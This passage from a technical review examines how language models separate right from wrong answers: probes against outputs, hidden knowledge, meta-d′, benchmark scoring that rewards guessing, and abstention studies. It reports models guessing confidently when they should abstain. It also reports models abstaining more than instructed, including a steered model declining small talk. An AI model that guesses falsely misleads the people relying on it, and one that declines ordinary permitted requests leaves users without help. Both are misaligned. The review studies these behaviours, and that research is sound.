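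The evidence score is the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options. Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUROC of this score, so it does not depend on the decision threshold. A negative d′ means that the model generally scored human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

| d′ for human against AI | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
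|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers of base models (range) | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers of post-trained models (range) | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated the classes in every model, on texts from sources that were not used to train the probes. The evidence is superficial, since a classifier that uses only word frequencies did as well or better (1.73 on the chats). The models' answers were mostly near chance, and many were clearly below it. Their thresholds were also badly placed. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

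Laubrock measured 34 properties of the chat messages to find out which were related to the models' answers. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of an AI author. In this corpus, however, the AI messages were more verb-heavy and had a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. The models may be relying on an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and impersonal, but this explanation cannot be tested with these data.

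### What post-training changed

On the same plain prompt, the post-trained version had a lower d′ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. Averaged by model family, the drop was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would lower AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41 for a model that starts at chance. With two more prompt wordings included, the mean drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with all three wordings.

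Labelled examples in the prompt helped less on the chats than on the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, where four examples nearly removed the error. Sixteen examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on the chats, but the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 stayed below chance.

A successful probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock therefore also swapped internal states between two versions of a model while they processed the same prompt, a method called activation patching. One test used Apertus, a model with 32 layers, before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate example answers. On the textbook summaries, fine-tuning had lowered its d′ from 0.43 to −0.04. At layer 16, replacing the fine-tuned model's states for the text with the base model's barely changed d′, but replacing its states for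 the question after the text raised d′ to 0.41. By the middle of the network, then, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers, the encoding of the text also contributed, so "misread" describes only part of the difference.

Post-training also made the threshold easier to move. Laubrock told the models in one prompt that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in another that 80% did. An ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, from the first prompt to the second. The base models raised them by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. The post-trained models' shifts were larger partly because these models give more extreme scores in general.

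A pilot with commercial models suggests that in larger models the problem may be a misplaced threshold rather than misread evidence. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the chat messages with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.90, but Opus labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ranked the messages worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.34 depending on the prompt.

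### Negated statements: the opposite result

Since the German texts are private, Laubrock repeated the analysis on 748 public pairs of true and false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false perfectly or almost perfectly in every model. The answers of two base models separated them poorly, with a d′ of 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised d′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value possible on this test. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the statements perfectly, and post-training made OLMo 3 somewhat worse.

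The two weak base models may have answered as if the word "not" were absent. A probe trained on their activations for simple affirmative statements ranked the negated ones in reverse, as it would if it had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together. Laubrock did not test whether the models' answers to individual items followed this signal.

Affirmative statements about diverse facts are, by comparison, a case where evidence is missing. In the OLMo 2 base model, the probe reached a d′ of only 2.15, and the answers already reached 1.79. Post-training barely changed the answers because there was little unused evidence.

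The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training helped with negation and hurt with authorship. In a keyword search of OLMo 2's data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true and none to judge whether a text is by a person or an AI. The search could have missed unusually worded requests, and a correlation based on only two tasks is weak evidence, so a training experiment followed.

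### A rule that works on news and fails on chats

Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled "human" or "AI". One comparison run used the same texts with random labels, and another used questions about each text's topic instead.

| d′ after fine-tuning | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|
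| New news texts | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels thus greatly improved the model's judgments of news and textbooks but made its judgments of chats worse than chance. The model appears to have learned a rule for news and applied it to chats. Laubrock tested this with a probe trained to recognise AI news in the original base model. The probe also ranked the chats in reverse, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for the model trained on random labels. Simple word-count classifiers trained on news fail on the chats in the same way, so the reversal comes from the texts themselves. Some features that mark AI authorship in news mark human authorship in chats.

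A single consistent rule can do well on one genre and badly on another, so a negative d′ does not have to mean that a model represents "AI-written" correctly and then reports the opposite. Swapping the answers would improve the judgments of chats but worsen those of news, so correcting such a model requires labelled examples from each genre.

The newspaper corpus comes from only 14 articles, which makes its confidence intervals too narrow, and outsiders cannot rerun the authorship tests on the private texts. The fine-tuning experiment shows that training labels can set the direction of a judgment, but the cause of the drop that followed OLMo 2's official fine-tuning remains unknown. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it.

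### Do models hold more facts than their outputs rank?

In these tests the evidence was in the prompt, or in the combination of a simple fact with the word "not". A stronger claim concerns obscure facts that a model has to recall. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

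K is an AUROC calculated over the candidate answers to one question. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations has a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities. A misplaced threshold cannot create such a gap, because K depends only on how a score ranks the candidates.

The researchers used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each one they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, so pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gave eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B's output probabilities favoured BMW and ranked three pairs correctly. The researchers also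 asked the model to check each candidate and used the probability of "True" as the score, which ranked five pairs correctly, while a probe ranked all eight correctly.

Across the questions, the probe's K exceeded the best output-based score's K by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral-7B and 14% for Llama-3-8B, an average of 40%. For Qwen3-32B, with only 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

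These gaps are much larger than the one Villuri and colleagues found on yes-or-no logic questions, where the logit margin contained most of the information a probe could extract. The form of the question may explain part of the difference, because checking a given name is easier than producing a rare one. The probability of "True" was also the best output-based score in every test Gekhman and colleagues ran.

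The practical gain was small. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%, so the probe achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement.

### Objections to hidden knowledge

A probe and a model's answer may disagree without both being confident. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the answer was uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong were rare on two of the three datasets, but common enough to matter on the third. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. Answers also contained evidence that the probes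 missed. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, while a weighted average of the two was 90.5% accurate.

The comparison also favours probes because they learn from labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the questions, the model beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and trailed it by 1.7 on the third. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in their training questions out of the test, so their probe could not succeed by memorising facts. The probe could still learn from the labels which activations accompany right answers, whereas the output-based scores used no labels.

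A probe may also detect something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined false answers that arise from strong associations in the training data. The components that mattered for these answers also mattered for correct recall. The activations mainly reflected whether the model was drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the answer was true. A probe would then catch guesses but miss false answers that come from these associations.

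A probe may also detect something any model's activations would show, such as how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On the full factual test sets, only Gemma's own activations gave better predictions than the best outside source, and in mathematics no model's own activations did.

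Models tend to fail on the same questions, which can hide any advantage of using a model's own activations to predict its errors. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time, so a probe that predicts one model's errors also predicts most of the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this group, a model's own activations predicted its errors better than the other model's activations did in all nine comparisons, but only by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. They still had no advantage in mathematics.

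This result weakens many claims that a model has special access to its own errors, but it applies less directly to hidden knowledge as *Inside-Out* defines it. Ashuach and colleagues predicted success from the question alone, whereas K compares answers to the same question, so a probe cannot raise K by recognising easy questions. A fair test would rank the same candidate answers with a probe on another model's activations. If that probe did equally well, the hidden facts would still be missing from the first model's outputs, but there would be less reason to think its own activations were the source.

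### How much of the evidence reaches the confidence score

A model's confidence can also fail to use the evidence behind its answers. AUROC is a poor measure of this failure because it also depends on how well the model does the task. Suppose a model labels reviews with a neutral threshold, its scores fit the two bell curves, and its confidence is the distance from the threshold. A right answer then gets higher confidence than a wrong one 80% of the time if d′ is 2, but only 66% of the time if d′ is 1, even though the confidence uses all the available evidence in both cases.

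Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that such an ideal judge would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If a model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 66% of the time, its meta-d′ is 1 and its M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) is 0.5. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call this kind of comparison metacognitive efficiency and distinguish it from a general tendency towards high or low confidence. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), an M-ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on information that did not drive the answer.

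Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d′ whenever possible, but they note that recent work has challenged the belief that the M-ratio is independent of task performance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that the method applies only to choices between two alternatives.

That limit invalidated a result in the first version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which applied the M-ratio to 224,000 answers that four models gave to open factual questions. Mistral had the highest d′ (1.60) and the lowest M-ratio (0.85), while Gemma-2 had the lowest d′ (0.95) and an M-ratio of 1.05. The model whose scores best separated right from wrong answers appeared to be the least efficient at judging its own answers.

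Cacioli has since withdrawn this finding, because the ratio applies only to two-way decisions and an open question doesn't involve one. Another weakness was that the calculation used the same number, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, as both the evidence and the confidence. If its values had fitted the two bell curves, every model would have had an M-ratio of about 1. Mistral's lower value may simply reflect the spread of its scores, which was more unequal than that of any other model Cacioli had measured.

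In the corrected version, the score removed about twice as much of the uncertainty about correctness for the best model as for the worst, Gemma-2. This difference affects how much a model gains from abstaining. At 50% coverage, the base Llama model's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, while Gemma's rose less, from 62.7% to 80.1%, though it remained higher. An intermediate version of the study had also reported that more accurate models have less informative confidence. With better marking, that pattern weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other.

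### Has factuality improved through knowledge or through awareness?

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models have become more factual mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. Their claim covers short factual questions that a model answers without tools such as web search. They suspect that even models with well-calibrated confidence cannot separate all their errors from their correct answers.

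In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, the AUROC of confidence on realistic factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation, a model with well-calibrated confidence, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71 must withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 it must still withhold about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is about 0.95 or higher. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most frontier models answer nearly everything and make many errors, while those with fewer errors refuse much more often. Yona and colleagues propose that instead of refusing, models answer and express uncertainty in words that match their internal confidence.

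They also consider the reply that the truth is present inside the model and researchers just need better probes. That would require a representation of truth that covers every rare fact, and they doubt one exists. The results of *Inside-Out* partly support each side. The probe found correct answers that the outputs ranked too low, but even when a model's samples included a correct answer, the probe scored a wrong one higher almost half the time.

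The claim about past progress rests on indirect evidence. The AUROC values come from different models, tasks and confidence scores, and include older systems such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The SimpleQA comparison covers many models at a single point in time. To separate growth in knowledge from growth in awareness, researchers would have to test successive models on the same questions and measure both accuracy and the AUROC of their confidence.

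## The view that training and scoring reward guessing

Training and scoring that reward guessing may explain why most frontier models answer nearly every question on SimpleQA Verified. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare such models to students taking an exam. The exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who wants the best mark should answer every question. *Nature* published a revised version with experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

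If wrong answers lose no points, a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Reinforcement learning makes responses that earn more reward more likely, so it can teach a model to guess habitually. If a model's guesses on some type of question are right 5% of the time, they earn 0.05 points on average, so training on accuracy makes abstention rarer. Developers can produce the same effect without training on a benchmark if they use accuracy to choose between datasets, methods or finished models.

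A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much accuracy scores can leave out. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Right when told to guess | 20.2% | 21.8% |

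On the plain questions, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. Its lead disappeared when both models were told to guess, so the lead came from a lower threshold for answering rather than more knowledge. GPT-5-mini also tended to skip the questions it was less likely to get right. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 9% of the extra ones it answered when told to guess.

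### Where the falsehoods come from

Scoring may explain why a model doesn't withhold a false answer, but not why it generates one. Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to pretraining, and prove that a model can learn to produce them even from text that contains none. Their proof reduces generating text to the yes-or-no problem of deciding whether an output is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors drawn at random. The language model serves as the judge. It accepts a text if it assigns that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Then

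generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, compares how often the accepted texts occur in the training distribution with how often the model generates them.

The inequality holds because each kind of misjudgment implies errors in generation. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the error's weight in the test. If the judge rejects a valid text, the model gave that text little probability. Apart from the two small corrections, the missing probability goes to errors.

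For example, suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and assigns each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies the correct date, which makes up half of the test. δ is zero because the judge accepts nothing. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the error rate of blind guessing.

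A second theorem estimates how many facts a model cannot know when the facts follow no pattern. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a term for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The guaranteed minimum error rate in this case is therefore about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

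These theorems do not show that falsehoods are inevitable, since a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The inequality still holds for that model because it abstains far more often than its training data does, which makes δ large. The result therefore applies to models that still imitate their data, as they do after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a small δ as a weak form of calibration, but δ concerns how often a model generates certain texts. A model that declines most questions can have a large δ and still state confidence levels that match its accuracy.

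The bounds are also only minimums. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times in training data, so few of them should be unknowable, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Counting letters is another task where errors come from the model rather than the data. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

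This half of the argument explains errors caused by missing evidence rather than by a misplaced threshold. If a date never appeared in the training data, changing the threshold cannot recover it. The model might still detect that it is guessing, and the other half of the argument covers whether it then abstains.

### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common the incentive is. Nine score each response, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They are GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

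The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, but its main measure is accuracy.

Ten benchmarks are a small but influential sample. Some tests do give credit for abstaining. For example, the collection behind one of the leaderboards includes a social bias test on which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but the featured leaderboard omits it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that more such tests will change little as long as the prominent ones reward guessing.

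Some prominent scoring has changed since the survey. Artificial Analysis' widely used Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of them, a knowledge test with 15% of the weight, now has a separate component for avoiding wrong answers, worth 5%. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, still counts only correct answers. Outside the index, the company's legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets all the other criteria.

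### Stating the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because an error costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The preprint misprints it as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

Suppose a model is given 100 questions, and its well-calibrated confidence is 90% on 40 of them and 30% on the other 60. If it answers all of them, it gets 36 + 18 = 54 right and 46 wrong. If it answers only the first 40, it gets 36 right and 4 wrong.

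| Scoring | Answer everything | Answer only above 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Errors cost 3 points | 54 − 138 = −84 | 36 − 12 = 24 |
| Abstaining earns 0.75, errors cost nothing | 54 | 36 + 45 = 81 |

The last two rows describe the same incentive on different scales. The *Nature* version uses the third scheme in its experiments because its incentives are easier to understand.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's engineering entrance exam has used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that benchmarks developers already report, such as SWE-bench, should include it. Without a stated penalty, a model that usually answers and one that often declines can each be best for some users, and nobody can say which one should score higher. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can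 be best at every penalty level by answering more often when the penalty is low and less often when it is high.

Their experiment tests whether such scoring would make developers more willing to adopt a method that reduces errors. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, checked whether their own two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. When the scoring was not stated, this check lowered accuracy in all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, but its score with one point deducted per error rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

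When the prompts included the scoring rules, the check improved the results at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining, so accuracy was unlikely to fall. The experiment shows that the choice of metric can determine whether a useful method looks useful, but not that any developer has rejected one for this reason.

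### Does benchmark scoring set the threshold?

Even a model with perfect discrimination, which knew exactly which of its answers were right, would gain accuracy by guessing at the rest whenever a guess had some chance of success. The incentive to guess therefore explains a low threshold but not confidence scores that rank answers poorly. If the scoring changed, a model with imperfect discrimination would still have to withhold right answers to avoid most of its errors, a loss that Yona and colleagues calculated.

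The argument also does not apply to yes-or-no classification. Right-or-wrong scoring can explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why a model says "yes" to everything, because accuracy penalises a bias like the one Qwen3-0.6B showed on Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

Even for abstention, Kalai and colleagues show that models have an incentive to guess, but not how that incentive affects their behavior. None of their experiments changes how a model is trained. The most relevant evidence in the preprint is a chart that OpenAI published in 2023, which shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chart suggests that post-training can distort confidence, but it doesn't show which reward was responsible.

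Training on human preferences is an alternative explanation for guessing. Developers train models on people's choices between responses, and if people prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", this training lowers the threshold for answering even without any benchmark. However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced falsehoods.

A low threshold for answering could also be left over from pretraining. A model that imitates its training data abstains about as often as the writers of that data did, and people seldom publish a text to say that they don't know someone's birthday. If the threshold does come from pretraining, benchmark scoring explains at most why post-training has not raised it.

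Differences between models are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. Developers compete on the same public leaderboards, but their models abstain at very different rates. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Companies design their own training rewards and can give credit for abstention even if public leaderboards don't. This includes OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors work or have worked.

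Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same explanation when it introduced its knowledge test, writing that unpenalised errors encourage models "and the labs training them" to attempt every question. This statement agrees about the incentive but does not measure its effect. A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same questions, vary only the reward for abstaining, and compare the change in threshold with the change that different preference data produce.

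### How a penalty changes the ranking of current models

The test, AA-Omniscience, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 and leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Its main result is a net score from −100 to 100, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Refusing costs nothing. This amounts to a confidence target of 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports accuracy, as a share of all questions, and a "hallucination rate":

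hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions that the model did not get right. The rate therefore differs from the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, and from the selective risk, which divides errors by the number of questions answered.

The threshold directly affects this rate. A model that fully answers every question has a rate of 100% if it makes even one mistake, and a model that refuses every question has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. Another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, was in first place on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 1%. A low rate can come from frequent refusal, so it is weak evidence of how much a model knows.

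A model's knowledge also affects its hallucination rate, and learning more can raise it. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 25/50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it skipped, it has 70 right, 25 wrong and 5 unanswered. It makes no new errors and its selective risk falls from 33% to 26%, but its hallucination rate rises to 25/30, or 83%.

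The Intelligence Index gives accuracy on this test twice the weight it gives to avoiding hallucinations. For the model with 50 right answers, another guess would raise the index only if it had more than about a two-in-three chance of being right. Indiscriminate guessing therefore no longer helps, at least on this part of the index.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI, know similar amounts but differ in how often they give a wrong answer instead of holding back. In September 2026, before the move to version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported hallucination rates of 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra, whose accuracy was 4 points higher. The announcement doesn't give the accuracy levels, but if they were 56% for Sol and 60% for Astra, then out of 100 questions Sol would answer about 40 wrongly and leave about 4 unanswered or partly answered, while Astra would have about 20 of each.

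On those assumptions, Astra leads by 4 points on accuracy and by 24 on the net score. With Sol's hallucination rate, it would lead by only 8 on the net score, so about two thirds of that lead comes from giving fewer wrong answers to questions it cannot get right. A higher threshold for answering cannot explain all of Astra's advantage, because withholding answers never raises accuracy. Telling both models to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, would help separate a change in threshold from a change in knowledge.

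On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy can be at most about 65%, because Fable 5.2, run at different settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64.

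With a penalty of 3 points per error instead of 1, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 a score of about 43, and Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it with any accuracy above about 49%. However, Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

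## Do models act on their confidence when they may decline to answer?

A higher penalty for wrong answers should make a model abstain more often, if the model can roughly estimate its accuracy and acts on that estimate. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models do this. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that confidence strongly influences which questions a model skips. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 points to 100 and found that models still answered almost everything.

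### Which questions models skip

Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options per question. They used 1,000 questions to calibrate the models' confidence and another 1,000 for the experiment. In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options, and the probability of the chosen option, adjusted by temperature scaling, served as the confidence score. Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. In Phase 3 the researchers altered one model's activations, and in Phase 4 they told the models how confident they had to be to answer. Since the confidence scores come from Phase 1, the option to abstain could not have influenced them.

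The Phase 2 prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and added that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek 671B | Qwen 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in Phase 1 | 63.7% | 55.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% |
| Abstained in Phase 2 | 56.6% | 27.2% | 82.0% | 43.8% |
| Accuracy on the questions answered in Phase 2 | 69.1% | 57.1% | 76.7% | 71.4% |

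The researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Their results therefore apply to models that abstain fairly often when a prompt gives them the option.

For GPT-4o, the fitted relationship between abstention and confidence C, on a scale from 0 to 1, was

log-odds of abstaining = 2.746 − 4.871 × C

The chance of abstaining is 78% at 30% confidence and 16% at 90% confidence. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text.

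The implicit threshold is the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues report 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma. The GPT-4o figure is doubtful because the equation above gives 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the 77% to a fit that also includes question difficulty, but adding difficulty barely improved the fit.

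GPT-4o's abstentions also followed its confidence only loosely. It skipped 57% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 5 points higher than on the full set. Its confidence reportedly had an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves with equal spread, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have raised accuracy to about 94%. That AUROC may be too high, since the paper gives two different values for Gemma's confidence, 0.81 and 0.62, but even an AUROC of 0.75 would have raised accuracy to 82%.

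The researchers also asked each model, in a separate pass, to rate its Phase 1 answer on a ten-step scale. This verbal confidence was worse than the token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Even so, each helped predict abstention in all four models when the researchers controlled for the other. Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted both measures, but they separated right from wrong answers no better than the probabilities did. There was no sign that Gemma's abstentions drew on hidden knowledge of which answers were right.

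### Changing confidence from the inside

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because some feature of the question affects both. To test whether confidence itself affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, adding a fixed vector to Gemma's activations while it processed a prompt. They took two groups of 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, one where the chosen option was far more probable than abstaining and one where the gap was small, and used the difference between the groups' average activations as the vector.

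Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of 500 new questions. Steering it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% with low-confidence steering and 53.7% with high-confidence steering, so a large change in how many questions Gemma answered again made little difference to its accuracy.

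The experiment shows that a direction in Gemma's activations controls abstention, but that direction may partly encode an inclination to abstain as well as confidence. The two groups of questions differed in both the average probability of the chosen option (64% against 29%) and the average probability of abstaining (12% against 27%). Kumaran and colleagues took the direction from Phase 2 to match the setting in which they applied it. A direction from Phase 1, where Gemma could not abstain, would be a cleaner test.

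The paper attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. However, its measure of the shift in confidence is the change in the best option's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always picks the most probable option, so this difference almost determines by definition whether it abstains, and the 67% adds little evidence that models act on their confidence.

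*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that steering can make a model abstain without good reason. Steering with a vector built from question-answering benchmarks raised abstention to 88–98% on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, but it also raised abstention on small talk from 8–14% to 64–90%. A steered Llama model responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no prior conversation or context. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma only on factual multiple-choice questions, so their test could not reveal such a side effect.

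### Telling a model how confident it must be

In Phase 4 the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to pick an option that meant asking an all-knowing "oracle" for help. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose, and the instruction and the model's own confidence had effects of similar size. The point at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain was roughly

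T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch where T equals its confidence. Solving the equation for confidence gives the threshold that GPT-4o actually used, which was about 54% when the instruction said 0%, 82% when it said 50% and 99% when it said 80%. GPT-4o was too cautious at every one of these settings.

The switch between answering and abstaining was also gradual. At 80% confidence, the fitted model abstains about 53% of the time when the instructed threshold is 50% and about 80% of the time when it is 90%. If it followed the instruction exactly, it would never abstain at the 50% threshold and always abstain at the 90% threshold.

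The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until T reached 80 and on an average of 34% above that. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced 100% abstention at T = 100. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at that setting, so the effect was not limited to the chosen wording, but the results for Gemma still come from a prompt selected for producing abstention.

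### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

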